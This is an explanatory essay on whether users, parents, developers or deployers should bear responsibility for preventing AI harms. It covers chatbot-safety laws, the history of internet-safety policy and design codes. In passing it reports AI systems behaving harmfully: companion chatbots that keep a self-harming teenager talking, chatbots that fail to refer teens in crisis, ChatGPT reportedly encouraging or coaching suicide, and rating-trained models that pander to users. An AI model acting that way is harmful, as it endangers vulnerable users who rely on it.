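# Safe defaults or user vigilance: who should be responsible for preventing AI harms

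## Who can prevent an AI harm, and by what means

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in an injury, a fraud or a leak of private data, more than one party could usually have acted to prevent it. These parties include the company that trained the model, any other company that turned it into a product, the person who used the product and, in some cases, that person's parent or employer. Governments, courts and companies disagree about how to divide the work of prevention among them. For about two decades, internet safety policy mainly taught children, parents and employees to protect themselves. Since about 2018, lawmakers have increasingly required companies to design services that are safe before the user does anything. AI chatbots reached the public during this change.

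A model is the program that turns an input, such as a typed message, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. The *developer*, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that trains the model. The *deployer* is the business or body that puts the model to use in a product or workplace. California's chatbot laws use the term *operator* for anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the state, and an operator may also be the developer. The *user* is the person who gives the system instructions or talks with it.

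### One conversation at one in the morning

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has been talking for three hours, late at night, with a character in a companion app, a chatbot that its maker markets as a source of friendship or emotional support. The app generates the character's replies with another company's general-purpose model. The girl mentions hurting herself, the character answers warmly and keeps the conversation going, and later that night she hurts herself.

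The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, which eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports, 8% had ever used an AI companion, and 79% had used either a companion or a general AI assistant. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also made four companion apps describe the models they ran between July and September 2025. Models of the company's own made up about 44% of the total at Chai, 33% at Character.AI, 17% at Nomi and none at Chub AI. Outsiders had trained the rest. (These shares count models, not conversations, so they do not show how much of the talking each kind of model did.)

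The developer could have acted first, months before the girl opened the app. It could have removed material that promotes self-harm from the text the model learned from. It could have used people's ratings of the model's answers to train it towards careful replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It could also have attacked its own model with trick requests and trained it to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues judge all of these methods useful but none of them reliable. Training on ratings can also make a model's answers pander to the user, which is a poor way to respond to a girl who talks of hurting herself.

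A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also filter and monitor conversations as they happen. A developer that releases the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) gives up most of that control, because anyone who downloads them can alter the model. In either case, the developer probably doesn't know if a particular user is fifteen.

The deployer is better placed to find out. It also writes the character, decides whether the app remembers earlier conversations, and chooses what happens when a user mentions self-harm. eSafety concedes that a company that rents or downloads someone else's model may not know what data went into it, but the company can still filter what users type and what the model sends back. Of the four apps, only Character.AI directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. It also notified under-18s once they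 had spent an hour on the service. Chai and Nomi did not direct such users to help, nor did Chub AI, which did not look for messages about self-harm at all. Nomi had seven staff, none assigned specifically to safety. These are the companies' own answers about three months of 2025, and some practices have since changed. For example, Character.AI withdrew its chat service from Australian under-18s in early 2026.

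There is some evidence that this layer around the model affects safety. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, describes a study that put 25 consumer chatbots through 75 simulated conversations with adolescents in crisis. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones, including at referring the user to help. The comparison cannot separate the app's effect from the underlying model's, but many companion apps run on models that outsiders trained, so the app plausibly accounts for at least part of the gap. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teen-relevant Reddit accounts, reaches a similar conclusion. The problems it describes came from the combination of instant replies, retained memory and adjustable personas, so improving the model's next reply would not fix them. The software around the model would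 also have to manage memory, persona and safety checks.

The girl could have closed the app, told someone, reported the character, or given her true age when she signed up. All of this was in her power in a sense, but it required a tired and unhappy 15-year-old to recognise the danger in something she found comforting. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts in parenting and teenager forums on Reddit, reports that emotional support is the benefit teenagers mention most often. One user valued a companion that was "always by my side 24/7". The girl would have had to resist that same constant availability at one in the morning.

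Her parents could have talked with her about the app, kept the phone out of the bedroom, or used whatever controls the company offered. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and its *ChatGPT for Teens* describes protections that are on by default for under-18s, along with "Quiet Hours" that parents can set once they have linked their account to their teenager's. But parents may still learn of a problem only after the fact, as did one parent in *What Parents Can See* who found encouragement toward suicide in a daughter's chat history. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several things that outsiders cannot yet judge about OpenAI's tools, including how many families have linked accounts, how quickly alerts reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one.

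Third parties could also have helped prevent the harm. A friend or teacher might have noticed something and told an adult. Phone makers and app stores can help more systematically by telling the app how old its user is. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and, together with app stores, to pass an age bracket to the app. The girl would fall in the 13 to 15 bracket, and the law would treat a company that received this signal as knowing her age bracket. If she uses a web browser, the company may not receive the signal and would then have to establish her age by other means.

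Without such a rule, each party can end up relying on another to prevent the harm. During the months that eSafety examined, the four apps relied on app store ratings, users' own statements of their age, or both. Apple's store applied its age checks only where parental controls were on. A child whose parents had not turned them on could get through unchecked, while the app's provider, Apple and the parents might each have assumed that someone else was checking. In February 2026, Apple announced stricter checks for adult apps in Australia.

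### When a default becomes a limit

The measures in this example protect the girl in different ways. *User vigilance* is protection that depends on the user, or a parent, noticing each danger and acting on it. A *safe default* is a protective setting or behaviour that applies unless someone with the authority to change it does so. A *mandatory limit* is a protection that the user cannot switch off.

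California has regulated one setting, the length of a chat, in more than one of these ways. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts it among twelve states that had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. The girl would have seen it about once in her three-hour conversation. Although the reminder appears automatically, the protection still depends on user vigilance, because nothing changes unless she puts the phone down.

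A second law, SB 1119, replaces that reminder with stricter requirements (text hosted by the news organisation CalMatters, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, attributes his death to coaching by ChatGPT. Operators that admit children must limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day, and must switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

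So the one-hour cap is a default for the girl's mother, who can lengthen it, and a mandatory limit for the girl. If there is no parent account, it is mandatory for the whole household. Calling a setting a "default" leaves out who has the authority to change it, which is the most important fact about it.

ChatGPT's parental controls are a looser safeguard. At launch, a linked parent could set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice and image generation, but the teenager could unlink the account, in which case OpenAI would notify the parent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*. Quiet hours set this way apply only while the accounts are linked. After that, prevention depends on the parent's vigilance.

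Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child, or discouraging breaks. The parental controls in the text that CalMatters hosts do not let parents adjust these protections.

Users may still be able to get round a limit that they cannot switch off. The two-hour daily cap covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a user who moves to another company's app starts a fresh count. Minors may avoid a limit that applies only to them by giving a false age. eSafety found that, before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, its service responded to some searches with a notice that the content was restricted in the user's country and a suggestion to use a VPN, a tool that hides a user's location.

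### Preventing, blaming and paying

People arguing about cases like the girl's tend to treat three questions as one: who is best placed to prevent the harm, who is to blame for it, and who should pay for it.

Preventing harm to future users requires a party that can foresee the danger and act on it without too great a burden. Several parties may qualify at once. Because any one safeguard can fail, Bengio and colleagues suggest that some harms may call for "defence-in-depth", meaning several independent layers of protection. They also say that policymakers still face the challenge of working out which actors are best placed to reduce which risks, which is harder because those actors share little information with one another.

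People blame a party for what it did, given what it knew or should have known. Suppose the girl's mother was asleep in the next room. She could have prevented the harm by taking the phone away, but few people would blame her for sleeping. Or suppose a hobbyist had removed the model's refusals and posted the result online for the app's company to use. Many people would blame him, but policymakers could not sensibly rely on anonymous hobbyists to protect teenagers. The girl may have lied about her age, but the company should have expected that, since regulators have long warned against taking users' word for their age.

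Who should pay for a harm is a separate question from who was at fault, because someone will bear the loss either way. If nobody else pays for the girl's treatment, her family does. A legislature might put the cost on a company because the company can insure against it and spread it over many customers, without assuming that the company behaved badly. A firm can also be plainly at fault but too small to pay. Adam's Law is narrower. It lets a child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke the law's rules sue that operator, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The act gives them no such claim against a separate company that trained the model, or against the app store, though either might have helped prevent the harm. An operator that followed every rule would owe nothing under the act, even if a child were harmed. Other laws may still apply, including comparative fault, which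 divides damages among the parties, including the victim, by their share of blame.

The three questions affect one another, most obviously because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But answering one does not settle the others. "Her parents should have been watching" is a judgement about blame, and it could be fair without showing that parental watching will protect the next child. "The company made money from her" may be a reason to make the company pay, but it does not show that the company could have recognised the danger in time.

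### The question and the three main views

The question is how far safeguards against AI harms should rest on users, developers or deployers, and it applies to adults as well as teenagers. In an office, the employer is usually the deployer and can choose settings that staff cannot change, much as a parent can under Adam's Law. Most of the evidence comes from children and office workers, though, so it may not apply to an adult using a chatbot alone at home.

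One view is that users and parents should carry most of the responsibility, with companies supplying the information and tools they need. Ambrose (2026) comes close to this view in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, which recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and more power for parents. A second view is that developers should make AI safe without relying on users to notice or do anything. The third is that each party in the supply chain should be responsible for the risks it can see and change.

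## Internet safety as advice to families

Much of the internet advice that parents still hear dates from 1994, when *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, a booklet by the newspaper columnist Lawrence Magid, set out rules for households starting to go online. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, produced it jointly with the Interactive Services Association, the industry's trade body. Seven online services, including America Online (AOL), CompuServe and Prodigy, sponsored it.

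### A pledge to keep by the computer

The booklet ended with six rules for the child to tear off and keep at the computer. The child promised not to give out an address, phone number or school name without permission, and to ask before sending anyone a picture or agreeing to meet someone they knew only online. The child also promised to ignore mean messages, tell a parent about anything uncomfortable, and agree with the parents on when and for how long to go online.

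Magid gave parents a longer list of advice. He suggested that they learn how each service worked, get to know their children's "online friends", and consider keeping the computer in a family room instead of a bedroom. He also wrote that heavy use late at night might be a clue that something was wrong.

He asked very little of the services, which he described as "commercial, self-regulated businesses". Many let parents block parts of the service, but parents had to phone or email the company to find out how. If a child received a threatening message, the parent was supposed to forward it to the company and ask for help. Nearly all of this relied on user vigilance, and even the blocking tools protected only children whose parents had asked for them.

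This approach was reasonable at the time. Magid thought that the dangers were real but uncommon, and that keeping children offline would be like telling them to skip college because some students become victims of crime on campus. In a 1995 column for the Los Angeles Times, he compared the internet to a great city with museums and libraries, where children needed to be "net smart" as they would be street smart in New York. Staff at the commercial services usually removed offensive posts, but no company ran the internet as a whole, and nobody could screen live chat before it appeared. Families therefore had to rely on parental involvement and blocking software. One such program, SurfWatch, listed about 1,600 sexually explicit sites.

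Parents could also see more of what their children did online. Magid (2019) recalls in *Reflections on 25-years of online safety advocacy* that most people in 1994 used a dial-up modem at home, school or work, and went online deliberately. He also recalls that almost nobody came to the booklet's launch. The media took an intense interest in it a few weeks later, when news broke that a teenage boy had travelled from Seattle to San Francisco to meet a man he had encountered online.

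### Congress chooses user control

In 1995 the US Senate voted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Some House members preferred to rely on parents, who could already "child-proof the family computer" with products on the market, and offered their own amendment as a substitute. Congress instead enacted both in 1996 as parts of the Communications Decency Act, and titled the House's version "Online Family Empowerment". The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), which struck down most of the Senate's version.

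The House's version is now known as Section 230, headed *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It sets a national policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control" over what individuals, families and schools receive, and to remove disincentives to developing filters that help parents restrict what their children see.

Section 230's best-known sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the service. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so they may moderate but do not have to. Brannon and Holmes, in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, explain that courts have read the law as blocking a wide variety of lawsuits. (Whether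 it covers text that an AI system writes is a separate dispute.)

A service could receive this immunity without giving parents any control. In 1998, Congress required providers to notify new customers that parental controls "are commercially available", but did not require them to supply the controls or switch them on.

### Why the Supreme Court preferred filters

The Senate's version threatened up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" messages to a minor, or displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. AOL, CompuServe, Prodigy and the Interactive Services Association, all of which had backed Magid's booklet, were among those who sued. In *Reno*, the Supreme Court reasoned as follows:

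1. Adults have a constitutional right to send and receive sexual material that is indecent but not obscene.
2. Online speakers usually could not tell who was under 18. No effective method existed for email or chat rooms, and checking credit cards would have cost most noncommercial websites too much.
3. Speakers who wanted to stay out of prison would therefore have to withhold lawful material from adults too. In a chat group of 100 people, for example, they would have to assume that someone was a minor.
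4. Such a burden on adults is unacceptable if a less restrictive measure would protect children at least as well, and the government has to show that none would.

The less restrictive measure was software that parents could install. The trial court had found that a reasonably effective method "will soon be widely available". That finding was partly a forecast, since the software of 1996 could block known sites and suggestive words but could not recognise explicit images. The government had not shown that a criminal ban would work better, so the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material. Section 230, which nobody had challenged, stayed in force.

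The justices knew that some parents would not use filters. The government had suggested that speakers could protect themselves from prosecution by labelling their material so that filters would catch it. The Court replied that speakers could not rely on labelling, because they could not know whether every guardian in America was screening for the label. But the Court did not treat the same uncertainty as a reason to doubt filters as an alternative to the ban.

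Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). This law covered only commercial web material that was "harmful to minors", and publishers could defend themselves by showing they had required a credit card or some other proof of age. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold until a full trial.

Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in the majority opinion that filters restrict speech less because they work at the receiving end. Adults without children notice no difference, parents can turn the filter off for themselves, and no publisher risks prison. Filters might also work better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, where the law would have had little effect. Filters could also cover email as well as the web. A commission Congress had set up under COPA rated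 filters 6.5 to 7.4 for effectiveness and age checks 5.5 to 5.9.

One objection was that Congress could not make parents use filters. Kennedy answered that Congress could promote them, and quoted an earlier ruling that courts "should not presume parents, given full information, will fail to act". This presumption determines who has to prove what, and the Court did not measure how many parents acted. Kennedy acknowledged "a serious gap in the evidence" about how well filters worked, which counted against the law because the government had the burden of proof.

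Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the majority should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, because filters were already on sale when Congress passed COPA and children were still seeing pornography. Filters, he wrote, missed some pornography, blocked innocent pages, cost about $40 and needed parents who were willing to choose limits and able to enforce them. More than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the workforce. At least 5 million were home alone at some point each week, and many would visit friends whose parents were more lenient.

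Breyer's figures suggest that even well-informed parents could not supervise a child while they were at work, a problem Kennedy's presumption does not address. The figures do not show that parents were careless. Kennedy's opinion left room for Congress to regulate if it had better evidence. Both cases concerned criminal penalties for publishing sexual material, so neither decided whether a legislature could require safer default settings.

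### Two laws that put duties on organisations

COPA never took effect, but the similarly named Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), also passed in 1998, did. COPPA applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and to others that actually know a user is under 13. These services must tell parents what personal information they collect and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. This puts a duty on companies, but it covers data rather than upsetting content or contact with strangers, and much of the protection still depends on a parent's decision. A general service that believed a ten-year-old's false birth date could avoid the duty, and the 15-year-old with the companion app would be too old to be covered.

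The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000 came closer to requiring a safe default. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, schools and libraries that receive federal money for internet access must block obscene images, child pornography and images that are harmful to minors. Staff may switch the filter off for an adult with a lawful purpose, so it is a default for adults but mandatory for children. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003.

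CIPA put the duty on the institution that provided the connection, whose position resembles that of an AI deployer, and not on websites. The article also describes site visits by a National Research Council committee that advised the government. Teachers and librarians often told the committee that filters mainly relieved political pressure and protected them from liability. Pupils could avoid the school's filter by going online at home.

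### Teaching children to swim

The committee's 2002 report argued for more education. CBS News reported at the time that it compared the internet to a swimming pool, where locks, fences and alarms all help but "by far the most important thing" is to teach children to swim. The article in Issues in Science and Technology makes the same case, because determined teenagers will always find a way round a filter. It also describes a teenager who put parental controls on her mother's AOL account so that her mother wouldn't "freak out" at the sexual solicitations the family was receiving online.

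Internet safety lessons spread quickly. *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) describes a national survey in which 45% of young American internet users in 2010 had received internet safety information at school, up from 30% in 2005. *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2013) reports that 47% of young people in 2010 had attended a programme hosted by law enforcement in the previous year, up from 21% in 2005. The two figures overlap because police often spoke in schools. The researchers examined 33 lessons from four well-known programmes and found that the most common messages were to tell an adult about anything uncomfortable and not to share personal information, both of which had been in Magid's pledge.

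Britain's main statement of this approach was the Byron Review's *Safer Children in a Digital World* (2008), which the clinical psychologist Tanya Byron wrote at the prime minister's request. She too used the swimming pool analogy, but gave more weight to what the pool's owner provides, including gates, signs, lifeguards and a shallow end as well as lessons. She wanted families, companies and government to share responsibility for reducing harmful material, restricting children's access to it and building their resilience. For schools, she recommended online safety across the curriculum, training for teachers and checks by inspectors. For companies, she recommended voluntary codes wherever possible, under a new national council. The council was operating by the time of DCSF's *Do we have safer children in a digital world?* (2010), a progress review for the government's children's department.

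Byron considered making protection the default but decided against it. She rejected requiring internet providers to filter content unless an adult opted out, selling new computers with filters switched on, and setting search engines to their strictest level by default. She reasoned that people disagree about what is unsuitable, especially for teenagers, and that parents might turn off a filter that blocks too much. Filters also do nothing about bullying or contact from strangers, so they could give parents a false sense of security. She preferred set-up screens that asked parents whether and how they wanted to use controls, because answering would make them think about the risks.

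Byron's own figures showed that voluntary controls were working poorly. Only 54% of parents of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used filtering software, and a third of children said they could get round the controls. One 16-year-old girl had set up the controls for her parents, to limit what her brother could see. Byron's claim that parents would switch off a strict default was a prediction based partly on focus groups with parents who had found filters frustrating. She recognised that she might be wrong and suggested that the government consider requiring default filters on new home computers if her approach had failed after three years. Britain later moved towards default filters at home.

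### What critics were saying by 2016

Critics objected first that the lessons concentrated on rare dangers. Jones and colleagues point out that few predators deceive young children online, and that young people's problems there are mostly sexual harassment and verbal aggression from peers, much as they are offline. None of the lessons they reviewed told pupils that online predators were relatively rare. In their 2013 evaluation, 38% of the police presenters who answered had made predators the main subject of their latest talk, while 7% of school staff considered predators the most important topic. The samples were small (91 presenters and 139 school staff). Magid had written in 1994 that reported cases were infrequent, yet three of his six rules were mainly about strangers.

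Few people had tested whether the lessons worked, and the largest trial before 2014 found that children remembered the material but did not significantly change their behaviour. The lessons also lacked features that had helped in other kinds of prevention teaching, such as practising a skill over several sessions; 86% of the police presenters had given their latest talk in a single session. The 2013 evaluation called most internet safety education "highly speculative and experimental". This criticism of how schools and police taught the subject leaves open whether better lessons would work.

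Even sound advice worked only if the child cooperated. Issues in Science and Technology cites a Girl Scout study in which 30% of girls had experienced sexual harassment in a chat room but only 7% had told their mother or father. Most feared that their parents would overreact and ban them from the computer. Children were therefore least likely to follow the rule about telling a parent when they expected to lose access for doing so.

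Another criticism was that the advice conflicted with the services' business. Families were supposed to limit their time online and keep personal information to themselves, but a service that sells advertising gains when people visit often and reveal their interests. The trial court's findings in *Reno* already included commercial websites' concern that age checks would reduce their revenue, because advertisers wanted sites that were widely available and frequently visited. In his 2019 reflections, Magid described software that tracks people to show them advertisements, and social media users who feel compelled to stay in constant contact. He still favoured teaching young people to protect themselves, but he acknowledged that their privacy also depended on policies beyond their control.

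In Britain, Fossi (2016), in *The need for parity of protection*, argued that online services did not consistently put child protection at the centre of their design. She worked for the NSPCC, a children's charity that was campaigning for regulation. She wrote that the places where children spent time online should have to meet safety rules, as parks and youth clubs did. In a study of more than 1,000 people aged 11 to 16, over half had seen online pornography, many by accident, for example through pop-ups. Twenty years earlier, the trial court in *Reno* had thought it unlikely that people would stumble on such material.

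Fossi wanted a statutory code of minimum standards for social networks, internet providers and mobile companies. Two years later, the NSPCC's *10 years since the Byron Review* (2018) found that the government had fully implemented only 13 of Byron's 38 recommendations. School inspectors were now assessing online safety, but the charity was still asking for a statutory code for the services.

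## Default settings and design duties become law

In 2018, while the NSPCC was still asking for a statutory code on child safety, the British Parliament ordered one on children's personal data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights, had campaigned for it. She won cross-party support for an amendment to the government bill that completed Britain's adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The amendment became section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to write an age-appropriate design code, a set of rules for the design of services that children are likely to use, including their default settings.

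The two officials who led this work at the ICO later wrote in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" was vitally important. Unlike COPPA, which exempted general services that did not know a child's age, the British test covers any service children are likely to use and counts everyone under 18 as a child.

The officials also said the duty fell on companies because technology had become too complex for parents and children to handle. In 2004, Justice Kennedy presumed that parents would act if they had full information. The code is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that a family's only real choice is often to accept a service's use of data or avoid the service.

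### The fifteen standards

The ICO consulted on a draft and held 57 meetings with interested groups. To the officials' surprise, much of the resistance came from the news media, which worried about age checks on their websites and about their advertising. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. According to the text in ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), it has fifteen standards, which ask a company to do the following:

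1. Treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration in design.
2. Assess the risks to children from its use of their data.
3. Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits those risks, or apply the standards to everyone.
4. Explain its use of data in clear language that suits the child's age.
5. Avoid uses of data that evidence has shown to be bad for children's wellbeing.
6. Uphold its own published rules.
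7. Set privacy settings to "high privacy" by default.
8. Collect and keep only the data needed for the features a child is using.
9. Keep children's data from others unless there is a compelling reason to share it.
10. Switch location tracking off by default.
11. Show children an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them.
12. Switch profiling off by default.
13. Refrain from nudging children to weaken their privacy.
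14. Make connected toys and devices conform too.
15. Provide prominent tools for reporting concerns and using data rights.

The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they apply the GDPR, so a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it treats children's data fairly. The code is not a new law, and nobody can fine a company simply for departing from it. But for serious breaches of the GDPR, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

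### Defaults, nudges and age

The seventh standard exists because many children never change the default settings. Other users may see a child's data only if the child changes a setting to allow it. By default, the company may use the data only to run the basic service, and personalisation and sharing with third parties stay off until the child switches them on. A company can choose a weaker default if it can demonstrate a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. Software updates must keep the child's choices, and new features must start at high privacy.

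Children can usually change these settings themselves. A 15-year-old can choose a public profile after being given an explanation of the risks. For younger children, the code suggests, but does not require, that companies consider notifying a parent or blocking changes unless a parent is involved. Location sharing has slightly stronger protection, because any option that shows a child's whereabouts to others must switch off at the end of each session.

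The code's thirteenth standard restricts nudges, design features that steer people towards one option while leaving the others open, because a default would protect few children if the company could persuade them to change it. Companies may not use nudges to get unnecessary data from children or to lead them to turn off a protection. For example, they may not exploit children's need for approval or preselect an older age on a sign-up form. The code welcomes nudges towards greater protection. For a child under six, it recommends presenting privacy as a simple rule and steering the child towards a trusted adult. A 16-year-old should get an explanation that supports a deliberate choice.

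These protections depend on the company knowing which users are children, which the third standard covers. A company that is too unsure of its users' ages can reduce the risks in how it uses data, find out more about their ages, or apply the standards to everyone. Age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking age, ranges from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. The ICO accepts a user's own statement of age where the risk is low. It discourages compulsory identity documents unless the risks warrant them, because some children have none and the demand also intrudes on adults. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* add that the standards on privacy settings require a company to know only whether someone is a child, whereas those on explanations and nudges call for an age range.

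In 2019, England's Children's Commissioner called the draft code's option of covering everyone "game-changing". Companies had often told her office that they could not keep young children out because no reliable age check existed. Under the code, a company in that position must protect all its users as if they might be children. This is only a minor inconvenience for adults, who start with high privacy and can change the setting in a moment. A limit that they could not switch off would be a much greater inconvenience.

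The code also requires companies to write a risk assessment covering dangers such as grooming, compulsive use and lost sleep. A company that finds a high risk and cannot reduce it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Companies must consider measures that work even if children never read the privacy information.

The code is based on data protection law, so it misses some features that affect children in much the same way as those it covers. Autoplay that uses a child's viewing history to keep videos playing probably breaches the code, but a feed that used no personal data would fall outside it, however hard it was to stop scrolling. The ICO also does not regulate content.

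Several companies changed their defaults around the time the code came into force. TikTok made accounts private for users aged 13 to 15, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. The former officials credit the code, but they are not neutral, and changed settings alone don't show that children came to less harm. California passed its own version in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it the next year on free speech grounds.

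Britain has since put part of the code's approach into statute, though the default settings themselves remain in the code. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amends the GDPR's article on data protection by design, a change that the 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* credits to Kidron. The business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* explains that, since 5 February 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design how they handle data.

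### From data to safety in general

In 2018, Australia's eSafety began working with companies, charities, parents and children on a set of principles called Safety by Design. Brookings' *Using ‘safety by design’ to address online harms* traces the idea to "privacy by design", which the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian had developed and the GDPR later adopted. Safety by Design extends that idea from the handling of data to how people treat one another online. A threatening message from a stranger, for example, can harm a child without any misuse of data.

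The Australian principles cover the provider's responsibility, users' control over their own experience, and transparency. Under these principles, a company should look for likely harms before it launches a feature and set safety options to the strongest level by default. But the principles are voluntary and set no mandatory limits.

Australia has also added firmer duties. Its Online Safety Act 2021 allows the government to publish basic safety expectations, and eSafety can penalise a company for refusing to report on how it meets them, but not for failing to meet them. eSafety used this power to get the companion apps' answers about their models and safeguards. Since December 2025, a separate law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and parents cannot waive this rule.

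In Britain, Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed in 2018 that social media companies should owe their users a statutory duty of care. Their work, for the Carnegie UK Trust, took workplace safety law as a model. Factory owners must look for foreseeable hazards and take reasonable steps to reduce them, without being given a complete list of forbidden accidents, and an inspector can check their work. A social media company would likewise have to identify the harms its service might cause, change the design, measure the result and repeat the process. The regulator would judge this process rather than individual posts.

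Their proposal consisted almost entirely of a duty to assess risks and act on the findings, and it prescribed no particular setting. One advantage is that the duty applies to a new feature or kind of product on the day it appears. But a company cannot be sure in advance what is enough, and the regulator may have to argue each case about what was reasonable.

The Online Safety Act 2023 took up the idea but split the single duty into many. Section 1(3) gives their purpose: services should be "safe by design", and should give children a higher standard of protection than adults. That subsection does not create an obligation of its own, so a regulator has to rely on the specific duties elsewhere in the Act. These contain all three kinds of protection:

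- **Risk assessment.** Companies must assess how people could use their service for illegal purposes and, if children are likely to use it, how it could harm them. The assessment has to cover the service's design and functions as well as its content. Companies must then act on what they find.
- **Mandatory limits.** Services must prevent children from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Those that allow such material must use "highly effective" age assurance. A parent has no power to lift this protection.
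- **Defaults.** These come mainly from codes that Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes under the Act. Where there is a significant risk of grooming, for example, services should by default hide children's locations and connections and stop strangers from sending them direct messages. A company that follows the codes counts as complying. It may use other measures, but then has to show that they meet the duty.

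The EU's Digital Services Act deals with children's safety mainly in Article 28, which requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure minors' privacy, safety and security. Small companies are exempt. The article's one clear prohibition is that a platform may not show advertisements based on profiling to someone it is reasonably certain is a minor, even if the child or parent consents. However, platforms do not have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so a company can remain uncertain about a user's age.

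The European Commission supplied much of the detail in guidelines published in July 2025. They recommend that minors' accounts be private by default and that autoplay, read receipts and push notifications stay off unless the young person turns them on. They also recommend age verification for pornography and that platforms review the risks their service poses to minors. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark for judging whether a platform has met Article 28. A platform that leaves autoplay on is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but it should expect to have to justify the choice. Other parts of the Act require the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo independent audits.

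Brookings observed in 2022 that European and British rules applied at least some design requirements to every user, while American proposals applied only to children and relied heavily on parental tools. The largest American change since then has followed the pattern of those proposals, although it came from a lawsuit.

### Meta accepts limits that parents can lift

In October 2023, a group of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They accused it of designing features that drove compulsive use among young people, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. The trial opened in California on 18 August 2026, and the parties announced a settlement eight days later. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge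 approved the deal, which took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

The totals in the announcements differ because Texas settled separately. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the main agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion. Adding Texas brings the number of attorneys general to 52 and the total to roughly $18 billion.

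The main protections for under-18s in the participating states and territories are time limits. A teenager may spend up to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). So each is a default for the parent and a mandatory limit for the teenager, as in Adam's Law. The limit applies across a teenager's multiple accounts if Meta detects them. Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions so that teenagers can still reach friends and family.

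Other terms divide up differently:

| Term for under-18s | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | Nobody in the family |
| No counts of likes and reactions | The California Attorney General calls this a ban; Meta describes it as a default |
| Autoplay | Stays on until the teenager turns it off, or a parent requires it to be off |
| Personalised feed | Stays on until the teenager chooses another feed, or a parent requires one |

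The measures in the last two rows depend on user vigilance, which supports part of a criticism by Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law. Bansal and Hendrix quote her as saying that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and does not change the algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, adds that it does not address infinite scroll. Jain's criticism applies less to the time limits, which take effect even if a parent does nothing.

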